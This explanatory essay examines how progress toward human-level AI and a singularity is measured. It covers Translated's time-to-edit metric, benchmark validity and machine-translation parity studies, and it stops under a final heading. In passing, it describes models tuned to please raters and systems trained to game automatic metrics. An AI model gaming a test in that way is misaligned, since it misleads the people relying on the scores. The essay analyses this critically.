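# Measures of Progress Toward Human-Level AI and What They Show About a Singularity

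## What human-level AI and a singularity mean, and what a measure would have to show

In its 2022 announcement *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*, the translation company Translated proposed the time that professional translators spend correcting machine translations as a measure of how close AI has come to a singularity. The Next Web (2023) brought the claim to a wider audience, calling machine translation "a compelling barometer for AI progress".

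A singularity is a point at which AI improves itself so fast that progress escapes human prediction or control. Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is the more modest idea of AI that matches people across the range of intellectual tasks. No one can directly measure how far away either is, so researchers and companies watch milestones, which are stated levels of performance on stated tasks. One is translation as accurate as a professional's. Another is the length of task that a machine can finish, which the evaluation group METR tracks as a "time horizon". How much a milestone shows depends first on which goal it is meant to track, and writers have defined these goals quite differently.

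### Surpassing people

Most later accounts of a singularity rest on an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

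Good's bar is very high, since the machine must beat everyone at everything. His argument also implies that each machine would design a better one, but not how much better. Suppose the first machine-made design adds one unit of ability, the next adds half a unit, the one after that a quarter, and so on. Every generation improves on the last, yet the total gain never passes two units. An explosion needs gains that don't shrink like this, and only evidence about how AI research works can settle whether the gains would shrink.

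The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its popular name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's passage and forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, adding that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. John von Neumann had used the word earlier, in a conversation reported by Stanislaw Ulam, when he spoke of ever-accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intellect was the essence of the event, and without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches. On this definition, even very fast progress is not a singularity unless it produces superhuman intellect.

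Vinge also described how the runaway might fail to happen. Engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work behind better hardware, so hardware improvement would level off, leaving some very powerful machines and no way to improve them further. This scenario is useful to forecasters because it suggests looking at whether machines are taking over the work of designing machines.

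Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works at Google, made the best-known forecasts of when human-level AI and the Singularity will arrive. His 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, repeats two forecasts from earlier books. The first is that by 2029 a machine will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which its written conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. The second is that the Singularity will come around 2045. Kurzweil defines the Singularity as people merging with AI and multiplying their own intelligence millions of times over. He uses the word as a metaphor and does not suggest that the rate of change becomes infinite. He expects enhanced humans to adapt as the change happens, whereas Vinge expected a runaway beyond any hope of control. In a Science Friday interview about the book, Kurzweil kept the 2045 date and said that a machine would probably pass the Turing test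 before 2029.

The 2045 date comes largely from the price of hardware. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). Kurzweil put the combined capacity of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ computations per second, and projected that $1,000 would buy that much by the mid-2040s. A world that spends $1 trillion a year on computing would then add a billion times the capacity of all human brains every year. AI Impacts found no reason in the argument for setting the threshold at a billionfold. On the same trend, the yearly addition would already match all human brains in the early 2030s. The argument has a larger gap on software. Kurzweil accepts that hardware is not enough and that software matters even more, but he argues that brain research will deliver the software in time without comparing the pace of that research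 with the pace of hardware.

### Matching people

The Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term AGI to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could do the work of human intelligence in almost any operation. Shane Legg coined the term independently in 2001, for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel.

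Later definitions differ mainly in which people the machine has to match. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme compares a system with skilled adults across most tasks. A "Competent" AGI performs at their 50th percentile, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the breadth and depth of a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues would test a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and measure what share of them the machine beats in each of ten mental faculties.

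These choices can change whether a system counts as human-level. Most adults cannot translate an Italian contract at all, so a mediocre translation program can beat the median adult and still fall far short of a professional.

Some critics think the whole standard is confused. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to each of the popular definitions. Outperforming people at "most economically valuable work" covers only tasks that pay, and doing any cognitive task that people can do leaves out physical ones such as walking. The paper also argues that human thinking is not general in the first place. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) adds that nobody has specified the distribution of tasks, how to combine different abilities, or the resources people and machines may use. This is a good objection to "human-level" as a formal property of a machine.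 It has much less force against a definition that specifies the people, tasks and conditions being compared, and such a definition can at least be tested.

### From a score to a singularity

A milestone is a result on some task. Treating it as a sign that a singularity is approaching requires three inferences.

1. From a score to human-level skill at the task. This breaks if the test leaves out the hard parts of the task, if the machine has already seen the answers, or if the people in the comparison were not much good at it.
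2. From skill at the task to general ability. This breaks if the skill came from training on a great deal of similar material and does not carry over, which is the objection of the AI researcher François Chollet, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports it: enough training data can buy skill without any general capacity to reason.
3. From general ability to self-accelerating progress. This breaks if AI research depends on something that extra intelligence cannot quickly supply, such as computing hardware or time for experiments, or if each advance makes the next one harder to find.

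Uncertainty accumulates along the chain. If each of the three inferences has a 70% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the whole chain has about a 34% chance.

The company Translated defined a "point of singularity" as the moment when top professionals take no longer to check a machine's translation than a colleague's. Human parity at this one task is a serious commercial and scientific goal, but reaching it would establish only the inference from score to skill. It would not be the singularity that Good, Vinge and Kurzweil wrote about.

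AI might also lead to a singularity without first reaching human level across the board. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Recursive AI" separately from AGI, as AI that can carry out the whole cycle of AI research and development without human input and so produce markedly more advanced systems. They list it among the kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. A machine that excelled at AI research but was poor at much else could then set off self-accelerating progress. If that is possible, evidence about how well AI does AI research bears on a singularity more directly than evidence about how well it translates, which bears on one through what it shows about general ability.

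### A spelling test

The concepts needed to judge these measures are familiar from educational testing. Suppose a primary-school teacher tests how well a class can spell by reading out the same twenty words every Friday and counting the correct answers. The word list and the counting rule together form a benchmark. The score is a proxy, a countable stand-in for the ability the teacher cares about. If adults take the same test under the same conditions, their scores provide a human baseline.

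The teacher needs a proxy because spelling ability is what social scientists call a construct, a quantity that nobody can measure directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the capabilities of AI systems as constructs too, unlike a person's height, which can be measured directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Twenty regularly spelled words make a poor test of English spelling and a worse test of literacy. One way to check validity is to see whether scores on two spelling tests agree, and whether they agree more closely with each other than with scores in arithmetic.

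AI benchmarks often lack such checks. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Only 32.4% compared the results with a human baseline, and a high score on one of the other benchmarks cannot by itself justify the phrase "human-level".

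Bean and colleagues take GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, as an example. The ability being measured is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the right answer. They judge it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics but are more doubtful that its scores are evidence of logical reasoning in general. They also warn that exams that forbid calculators use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a good score on questions borrowed from them does not predict how well a model will handle harder numbers.

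In the classroom example, the test is saturated once the best pupils all score 19 or 20 and it can no longer separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated only if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest anyone has observed on it. Models can reach the human baseline before this happens. If adults average 15, two pupils who score 16 and 18 have both passed the adults, but the test still separates them. Once a benchmark is saturated, ability can keep growing while scores stay flat, because the test has no room left to register the growth.

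Extrapolation extends a past trend into the future. If the class average on a twenty-word test goes from 8 to 10 to 12 in three weeks, a straight line reaches 20 four weeks later and an impossible 22 the week after that. The error is easy to see because the maximum score is known. It is much harder to see with the price of computing or the time translators spend on corrections, where the trend may bend at a point nobody knows beforehand.

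Now suppose the head teacher starts rewarding classes for their Friday scores. The teacher drills those twenty words and the scores climb, but the pupils spell other words as badly as before. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its general form in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about audits of British universities. She wrote that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

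*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes how the same thing happens to AI benchmarks when developers train models on public data that includes the test questions, report results selectively, or tune a model to please the people who rate it. Bean and colleagues note that test questions are likely to leak into training data even when developers act in good faith. When other researchers wrote new questions similar to those in GSM8K, models' scores dropped significantly.

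### Three kinds of speed

Much of the evidence about progress consists of times, and "speed" can refer to three different ones. For example, a professional translator might need forty minutes to translate a business letter unaided. A machine might translate it in two seconds, and the translator might then spend ten minutes checking and correcting the result.

The forty minutes are the human task time, which depends on the letter and the people who translate letters, not on the machine. METR's time horizon uses this unit, so a forty-minute horizon does not mean that the machine worked for forty minutes. The ten minutes are the correction time, which Translated measures. Correction time falls as the machine's output improves, though better editing software could lower it too. The two seconds are the machine's running time. A chip twice as fast would cut them to one second without changing the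 other two times. A machine that took an hour to translate the letter but made no mistakes would be far more useful to the translator.

Researchers disagree about whether speed belongs in the definition of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed at simple mental tasks one of their ten components of AGI, worth a tenth of the total score, so faster hardware could in principle bring a machine closer to AGI. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and networks. They would still measure it, because a system that fixes a software bug in a minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. Vinge thought that speed alone would give only "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a dog's mind, sped up to live through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever reach a human insight.

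The speed in the title of Translated's announcement refers to how much the correction time falls each year.

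## Production records: how long translators take to correct a machine

Translated's freelancers check and correct machine translations in an editing program called Matecat, which records how long they spend on each segment of text, usually a sentence. In 2011 the company chose a measure of translation quality based on these records. The measure, called time to edit (TTE), is the time a translator spends on a segment divided by the number of words in the original. A translator who needs 30 seconds to check and correct a twelve-word sentence has a TTE of 2.5 seconds per word.

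The 2022 announcement drew on more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers, whom Translated describes as its highest performers. The company matches translators to jobs with software that ranks them on over 30 factors, such as past quality, punctuality and subject knowledge. The times therefore come from people who are unusually good at the work.

### What went into the average

The published average covers only part of what these people edited. Translated kept completed jobs of high quality into six languages for which training data is plentiful and machine translation already worked well: English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. It also kept only sentences with no match in the translation memory, a store of earlier translations that the program searches for reusable text. From these it then removed:

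- sentences that the translator left unedited;
- sentences that took more than 10 seconds a word, which suggested an interruption or unusually difficult text;
- adaptations between variants of one language, such as British to American English;
- jobs for large customers, whose customised systems make correction much faster than average.

TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023) reports that translators took an average of about 3.5 seconds a word to correct machine translations in 2015 and about 2 seconds when the firm announced its timeline.

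MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* explains the 1-second target as the time a translator needs to read and process the text, which even a perfect translation requires. Reaching that target would be what Translated calls the "point of singularity", when machine translation is on par with a colleague's work.

*Insights from Gathering MT Productivity Metrics at Scale* (Kirchner, 2020) gives some outside support for that figure, using similar records from the computer maker Dell. In one sample of translations into German, translators opened 501 machine-translated segments and decided they needed no changes. These segments averaged seven words and took 8 seconds each, or about 1.1 seconds a word.

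### Extending the line

The average fell from 3.5 to 2 seconds in seven years, or about 0.21 seconds a year. At that rate, it would reach 1 second in a little under five more years, around 2027. MultiLingual reported a projected date of 2027 or 2028 but put the yearly fall at only "a little more than one-tenth of a second", which is inconsistent with that date. At 0.12 seconds a year, the average would take more than eight years to fall another second, reaching 1 second after 2030.

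If the same line continues below 1 second, it reaches zero around 2031, when translators would approve text without spending any time on it. That is impossible, so the decline must slow at some point, and the date of parity depends on when.

The trend may flatten before it reaches 1 second. Suppose the time above that 1-second floor shrinks by the same proportion each year, as happens when the easy errors disappear first. That excess was 2.5 seconds in 2015 and 1 second in 2022, so it would fall to 0.4 seconds in 2029 and 0.16 in 2036 without ever reaching zero. This curve gives a total of 2.9 seconds for 2017, whereas the straight line gives 3.1. MultiLingual reported a 2017 average of around 3 seconds, which fits either. Translated's own chart looked straight, but the two forecasts differ clearly only near the floor, and the 2022 average was still twice the floor.

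### The sentences that needed no correction

A better machine produces more sentences that translators leave unedited, so removing those sentences has an odd effect. This table illustrates the effect with invented numbers for 100 sentences of equal length each year.

| | Unedited (1 s a word) | Lightly edited (2 s) | Heavily edited (4 s) | Average of all | Average of edited only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
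| Year A | 20 | 40 | 40 | 2.6 s | 3.0 s |
| Year B | 60 | 10 | 30 | 2.0 s | 3.5 s |

The machine in Year B is better. Three times as many sentences need no correction, and the true average has fallen by 0.6 seconds. But the filtered average has risen by half a second, because most of the sentences that became perfect were ones that translators used to fix quickly. Filtering them out leaves a higher proportion of hard sentences.

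Phrase's *98*, an article by another translation-software company, gives this as the reason for keeping unedited segments in its own averages. In its example, three segments of a five-segment job need corrections lasting 6, 8 and 10 seconds. After an improvement, only the 8-second and 10-second corrections remain. The average for edited segments rises from 8 to 9 seconds, while the average for all five falls from 4.8 to 3.6. (Phrase counts an untouched segment as zero seconds in this example, which ignores the time someone spent reading it.)

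Translated filtered out unedited sentences because they provide no information about editing time and because the company needed to compare several years. But the filter makes comparisons between years unreliable. The reported improvement may still be real, but the true slope could be steeper or shallower than the published one, depending on how the share of unedited sentences changed. Translated did not publish that share.

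The filter also makes it harder to tell when a machine has reached parity. Every sentence in the filtered sample contains at least one correction, so its time includes both reading and changing something. If reading alone takes 1 second a word, the average for edited sentences should stay above 1 second however good the machine becomes. If a machine got 99 sentences in 100 exactly right, the average would include only the one it got wrong. To test for parity by its own definition, Translated would have to put the unedited sentences back. It seems to have the times for them, because it cites the stability of editing time on perfect translations as evidence on another point.

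The limit of 10 seconds per word matters less but probably also affects the slope. It excludes a twenty-word sentence that takes more than 200 seconds to correct. Machine translation was worse in 2015 than in 2022, so the limit would have excluded more sentences in 2015 and lowered the average correction time more.

### Why the line was straight

Average correction time fell smoothly through two changes of translation system, although Translated had expected a distinct drop whenever a much better kind of system arrived. The early data came from Google's statistical system, which chose translations by how often words and phrases had corresponded in past texts. Google's neural network replaced it, and most translators later moved to ModernMT, Translated's own neural system, which learns from their corrections as they work. Translated thinks the decline was smooth because the freelancers chose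 their own system and switched when they liked, which spread the effect of each new system over time.

That accounts for the smoothness. For the straightness, Translated offered what it called an initial hypothesis: each further unit of quality needs exponentially more resources than the last, and the resources have in fact been growing exponentially. In symbols, let R be the resources that go into translation systems, and suppose that each doubling of R takes a fixed b seconds off the time to edit:

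TTE = a − b · log₂ R

If R doubles at regular intervals, log₂ R rises by the same amount every year and TTE falls in a straight line.

The company's own figures give an idea of the cost. It assumed that computing power doubles every two years, which makes it about 11 times greater after seven years. It also cited an OpenAI estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. If algorithms improved as quickly from 2015 to 2022, the two together multiplied effective computing by about 500, or nine doublings. The 1.5-second fall then works out at roughly 0.17 seconds per doubling, and going from 2 seconds to 1 would take six more doublings, a further sixtyfold increase. (This leaves out the growth in translated text, which Translated put at 6.2% a year.)

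Translated did not test the hypothesis. If it is right, each gain takes more computing power, data and research than the one before, and progress stays steady only because people keep supplying much more of them. That would make the trend poor evidence for the intelligence explosion that Good imagined. Even if the hypothesis is wrong, the trend is a straight line, so it shows no acceleration.

### Does a shorter time mean a better translation?

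Time to edit has advantages over earlier evidence. *The March Towards AI Singularity and Why It Matters*, a post on the blog of Translated's own product, ModernMT, criticizes earlier claims of human-quality translation for resting on a few hundred news sentences and on raters who were not professionals. Translated's data came from professionals doing paid work to real deadlines, on texts ranging from literature to technical documents, and the chart covered seven years.

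The measure also captures effort that automatic scores miss. BLEU, the best known of these scores, counts the word sequences that a machine's output shares with a reference translation. Edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one text into another. A wrong digit in a drug dose is a single-character edit, but a translator may need a minute with the source text to find it. The amount of editing can also fall without translators working faster. In Dell's records for one category of Korean text, Kirchner found that editing fell by 48%, but translators corrected 7% fewer words per hour.

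Dell's data show a trend similar to Translated's. Across nine languages, the trendline for translators' speed rose from 1,050 words an hour in January 2018 to 1,300 in November 2019, or from 3.4 seconds a word to 2.8. Dell used Microsoft's systems and had no stake in Translated's claim. But its monthly figures were noisy, and Kirchner concluded that translators' speed depended on several things besides the quality of the machine's output.

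An experiment can hold some of those things constant. *DivEMT* (2022) compared translating from scratch with correcting drafts from two systems, Google Translate and the open-source model mBART-50. The systems date from 2021, and the study is now mainly of historical interest. Eighteen professional translators worked from the same English texts into six languages, with three translators for each language. The texts were rotated so that each went through all three conditions in every language. The translators were not told that there were two systems.

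Google's drafts scored better on automatic measures, and translators corrected them faster than mBART-50's in all six languages. This is good evidence that correction time responds to the quality of the draft. But the times also differed greatly from language to language, as these figures show (converted here from words per minute to seconds a word):

| Target language | From scratch | Correcting Google Translate |
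|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 3.4 s | 2.4 s |
| Dutch | 4.4 s | 2.1 s |
| Arabic | 4.6 s | 2.8 s |
| Vietnamese | 5.9 s | 4.6 s |
| Italian | 6.8 s | 3.2 s |
| Ukrainian | 7.5 s | 4.9 s |

Correcting Google's draft took 2.8 seconds per word longer in Ukrainian than in Dutch, a gap almost twice as large as the improvement Translated reported over seven years. Translators accepted about a quarter of Google's sentences unchanged for Dutch and Italian, but about 3% for Ukrainian and Vietnamese. Individual translators account for some of the differences, since each language had only three, all using an unfamiliar editing program on short extracts about mixed subjects. Still, a pooled average like Translated's could change because the mix of languages, texts or translators changed, even if the machine stayed the same. Translated limited this problem by using only six target languages, but it published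 a single average for all of them.

Translated considered two other explanations for the fall and judged both negligible. One was that Matecat itself had improved, but the company said translators' times on perfect translations had stayed stable. This is a reasonable check on how fast people read and approve a sentence, but it can't detect a feature that speeds up corrections, because perfect translations need none. The other was that the translators' standards had changed, but the company said the error rate in finished work had not changed significantly. That makes it less likely that translators were saving time by doing sloppier work, though the company could still have become better at finding translators who were equally accurate and faster. The ModernMT article describes the progress as highly dependent on the efficiency of Translated's whole production operation.

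Translated sells the system whose progress it measured, and it chose the metric, the filters and the definition of success. This doesn't make the records wrong, and the Dell data suggest that the direction is right, but the precise slope and the date derived from it depend on Translated's own account.

Machine translation looked worse in 2022 when measured by error rate than by correction time. Translated put the machine's output at around 50 errors per 1,000 words, or one in every twenty words. Review by a top translator cut that to about 10, and a second review to 5. Yet the time needed to correct the machine's output had already fallen more than halfway from its 2015 level to the supposed level of perfection.

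Correction time can fall either because the machine makes fewer errors or because its errors are harder to see, since a translator spends no time correcting a mistake they overlook. Newer systems make the second more likely. Colliander (2026), in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, reported experts' warnings that the more natural AI translation sounds, the harder it is to find the errors that matter. Translated's *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft* calls this danger a "fluency trap", in which an editor misses a serious technical error because the sentence around it reads perfectly. The steady error rate that Translated cited in 2022 is some evidence against this problem in the earlier years. But that figure predates the use of large language models for most first drafts, so a falling time to edit today would need a fresh check of the finished texts.

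### From editing text to "translating speech"

Translated's chief executive, Marco Trombetti, said that everyone in the field understood that "we are approaching singularity in AI" and presented the company's chart as a measure of how fast. In the same announcement, the company promised that machines would never replace humans, which is hard to reconcile with a singularity in any usual sense.

Trombetti was more careful with TNW. He expected parity within the decade for the top ten languages and for material of average complexity. He said a few languages and specialised fields had already reached it, while some rare languages might never do so. TNW reported these limits and called his definition of singularity questionable, though its article also described a singularity as the point where machines become smarter than people.

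Other outlets left out the limits and misdescribed the measure. Protothema's *Humanity may reach Singularity within just 7 years, trend shows* (2023), a reprint of a widely copied story, wrongly described the metric as an AI's ability "to translate speech at the accuracy of a human". The translators had corrected written text, and Translated had timed their corrections rather than scored the machine's accuracy. The confusion may have started with a line in the announcement that listed speech transcription among the fields the texts came from. Translating speech is a different task because the machine must first work out what someone said. ProPakistani and Sciencing's *We Have No Idea What Happens After Technological Singularity* repeated the mistake.

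PC Gamer's *Machine translation startup predicts humanity's impending obsolescence* said Translated had concluded that a technological singularity was "likely to follow" once its AI matched human translators. Translated had argued only that translation is so hard that solving it would come close to producing general intelligence. It did not explain how a good translator would start improving itself. The PC Gamer writer also doubted that progress in language could predict a singularity.

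Protothema's "7 years" looks like Trombetti's "within this decade" counted from January 2023, with an outer limit for some languages presented as a deadline for humanity. OKDIARIO's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* (2026) kept the same end date, 2030, without new data. It gave the average time to edit "today" as close to 2 seconds, which is the 2022 figure. OKDIARIO added that near-human translation is not the same as AGI.

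### What has happened to the trend since 2022

Translated first brought its date forward. Translated's *Introducing Lara, a Breakthrough Translation AI System* (2024) announced a new translation model and said that the company expected to reach "language singularity" in 2025. The company still defined this as the point at which checking the machine's work takes the same time as checking a colleague's. On the 2022 trend line, the average for 2025 would have been about 1.4 seconds per word, so the company was now predicting faster progress than its own trend. Trombetti told the Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore that the next year's system would reach "one second per word". The plan relied on nearly seventeen times as much computing. Translated's *The Power of Languages* put Lara's training at 1.2 million hours of processor time and the target for 2025 at 20 million.

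Around the same time, the company began measuring progress toward the same goal in other ways. Translated's *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities* charts "progress toward language singularity" in errors per 1,000 words, with median and top professionals for comparison. Translated's *The Future of AI Translation* defines the "translation singularity" as output indistinguishable from a top human translator's. These are sensible goals, but a system could reach one without reaching another. For example, a translation with very few errors could still take a long time to check if each error were hard to find.

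Translated did not announce parity in checking time by the end of 2025, the target year. In November, Translated's *Toward Universal Understanding* (2025) described a new version of Lara as "approaching" the quality of a single human pass for user-generated content, such as reviews and chats, in the most widely spoken languages. In December, Translated's *Translation and the Limits of Today’s AI* (2025) reported a talk in which Trombetti used translation to show where current AI systems fail. In May 2026, *The translation singularity* (2026), a blog post by the competing service MachineTranslation.com, pointed out that the 2025 deadline had passed, though it described the target as matching the quality of the top 1% of translators.

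By July 2026, Translated's main product news no longer mentioned a singularity. *Introducing Lara 3* (2026) presented blind human evaluations, running speed and price, but no figure for time to edit. The undated article that warns of the fluency trap still refers to a linear decline "for over a decade" and says that parity in checking time is rapidly approaching, but it gives no numbers.

The latest public average appears to be the 2022 figure of 2 seconds, although the forecast is only now becoming testable. The 2022 line puts the 2026 average at about 1.1 seconds, while the curve that flattens towards the floor puts it at about 1.6. A new average, calculated with the old filters, could show which is more accurate.

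## Controlled comparisons: machine against human translators

A parity experiment compares a machine's translations with ones that people wrote from scratch. Time to edit cannot show which are better because it involves no such comparison. Researchers commission human translations of a set of texts, run the same texts through the machine, and ask raters who know both languages to score the results without telling them which is which. If the average scores differ by no more than chance could explain, the researchers report human parity.

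Small design choices can decide the result. The raters may be crowd workers or professional translators who know which errors to look for. They may see a whole document or one sentence at a time, in which case they cannot notice that the machine called the same official a "minister" in one line and a "secretary" in the next. The human translator may be a careful specialist or a hurried freelancer who started from Google Translate.

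### Why "no significant difference" is weaker than "equal"

Suppose a professional translates 90% of sentences acceptably and a machine 80%, a gap most clients would notice. A test with 50 sentences from each might find 45 acceptable human translations and 40 acceptable machine ones. A standard significance test gives p = 0.16, which means two equally good translators would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the researchers would report parity. A test of this size would miss the ten-point gap about 70% of the time. With 500 sentences from each translator, the same percentages would give p far below 0.001.

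The small test's 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from 4 points in the machine's favour to 24 points in the human's. To show that machine and human translations are equal, researchers would have to decide beforehand what gap is negligible, say 2 points, and collect enough ratings for the whole interval to fit inside that limit. Parity claims in translation have usually rested on the weaker standard of finding no statistically significant difference.

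### Microsoft's claim of 2018

Microsoft made the best-known of these claims, about news translated from Chinese into English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between human and machine scores on a test set. In each round, 15 bilingual crowd workers rated translations. They saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The researchers included deliberately damaged translations to catch inattentive raters, and adjusted the scores for how strict each rater was.

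The best Microsoft system averaged 69.0 and a human translation made from scratch averaged 68.5, not a significant difference. The system did significantly better than two other human versions. One was a Google translation corrected by a person, which scored 67.3. The other was the official reference translation from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, whose test set Microsoft used. It scored 62.1, about the same as the previous year's best machine. Hassan and colleagues explained that such references often come from crowd workers, some of whom use online translation or barely know one of the languages. If they had compared their system only with the official reference, they could have reported that it was far better than human translators.

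The headline averages combined three rounds of rating on the same sentences. In three more rounds on fresh sentences, the from-scratch human translation beat the same system every time, by 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points, though none of these gaps was significant. If the two were equally good, the human version would win all three rounds one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence of a real gap. But the experiment could not rule out a gap of a point or two.

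Hassan and colleagues did not claim that their result carried over to other languages or kinds of text, and they pointed out that a system at parity can still make errors. In a sample of 500 sentences from their best system, 7.6% contained wrong words and 5.5% had words missing.

### The re-tests

Two groups published re-tests in August 2018. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators to choose between the human and machine versions, judging accuracy and fluency separately. The raters compared isolated sentences in one condition and whole documents in the other, and they preferred the human version more strongly when they read whole documents. Läubli and colleagues concluded that machine translation had become good enough that the decisive errors were hard or impossible to spot in a single sentence. Testing on single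 sentences therefore favours a finding of parity.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) examined the source texts and the raters' skill. Part of the Chinese test set was English news that had been translated into Chinese, so the machine was translating it back. Translated text is easier for a machine because it tends to be simpler and more literal than original writing and often keeps traces of the first language. On texts first written in Chinese, the re-test found evidence that the human translations were still better. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did and were better at telling the human and machine translations apart.

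The critics then published *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), which recommends using professional translators as raters, showing them documents instead of isolated sentences, scoring fluency as well as accuracy, and using texts originally written in the source language. It also advises against heavily editing the human translation for fluency, because changes to the English may depart from the meaning of the Chinese and make the human translation look less accurate than it was before editing.

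Parity claims sometimes survive stricter tests. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) re-examined such claims for three translation directions in WMT's 2019 evaluation. Only the claim of parity from English into German survived.

### WMT's results for 2025

WMT's organizers now follow much of this advice. For the 2025 evaluation, they used recent texts originally written in the source language and showed them to raters as documents (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Professional agencies produced the human reference translations. For most language pairs, raters marked every error as minor or major and then scored each passage, usually about 100 words, from 0 to 100. The organizers grouped the systems into clusters so that each system was significantly better than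 those in lower clusters.

In 2025, the human reference reached the top cluster in only 6 of 15 language pairs. In the other nine, at least one machine scored significantly higher than the professional translation. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) had reported the human reference in the top cluster in 7 of 11 pairs the year before. The languages and texts changed between the two years, so the drop from 64% to 40% does not measure a year's progress. Still, the machines achieved their 2025 results on harder material, because the organizers chose difficult news articles, social media posts and speech transcripts.

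The type of rater varied by language. This table groups 13 of the pairs by who rated them:

| Raters | Human reference in the top cluster | At least one machine significantly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translators or linguists | English to Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese and Korean; Japanese to Chinese | English to Chinese |
| University linguists, researchers, annotators and students | None | Czech to German and Ukrainian; English to Czech |
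| Paid online crowd | English to Egyptian Arabic | English to Russian, Serbian and Ukrainian |

The human reference was in the top cluster in five of the six language pairs rated by professionals, and in one of the seven rated by others. This is consistent with the 2018 re-tests, but the raters' skill may not fully explain the difference. Machines also have less training data for Icelandic and Estonian than for Russian or German, and different agencies produced the references for different languages.

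*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) gives more direct evidence that raters matter. It had highly skilled professionals re-rate English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 evaluation. The professionals found 90% of the errors that WMT's raters had marked, while WMT's raters had marked only 21% of the errors that the professionals found. Some of the extra errors may be matters of taste, but raters who overlook most of the faults in two translations will have trouble telling which is better, and that favors a machine whose faults are subtle.

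The raters' speed is another reason for caution. WMT's English–Ukrainian raters spent an average of 0.3 seconds per source word in 2025, compared with 1.0 for English–Japanese. Translated estimates that reading alone takes about 1 second per word. Kocmi and colleagues found that speed did not predict how well raters agreed with one another, but two hurried raters can agree on the obvious errors while both missing subtle ones.

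The human references have faults too. *REBEAL* (2026) examined expert ratings from WMT's evaluations of 2022 to 2024. The human reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but no longer reliably did so in 2024. Raters found at least one error in 18.6% to 86.7% of the reference passages, depending on the language pair. A system that beats a WMT reference has therefore beaten the translation an agency supplied, which may be well short of the best a professional can do.

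### Where machines still fall short

These results are strong evidence that machines match or beat ordinary professional work in several major languages. But in 2025 the human translation into Icelandic beat the best machine, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 20 points out of 100. The human translation into Japanese was also alone in the top cluster. For Maasai, a language spoken in Kenya, the best machine averaged only 11.5 points.

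Machines scored lowest on transcripts of speech, probably because the software that made the transcripts introduced errors. They scored highest on fiction. The best system translating into Estonian, for instance, averaged 96.8 on fiction and 71.0 on speech transcripts. These scores do not show that literary translation is easy, because the English fiction came from a single amateur story that the organizers had not selected for difficulty. Grading by errors also gives a high score to a translation that has no mistakes but flattens the author's voice.

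Automatic scoring alone would have been misleading. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it well below the best systems. Some competitors had trained their systems to score well on one of the automatic metrics, which is the situation Goodhart's law describes.

### Fewer human translations to compare with

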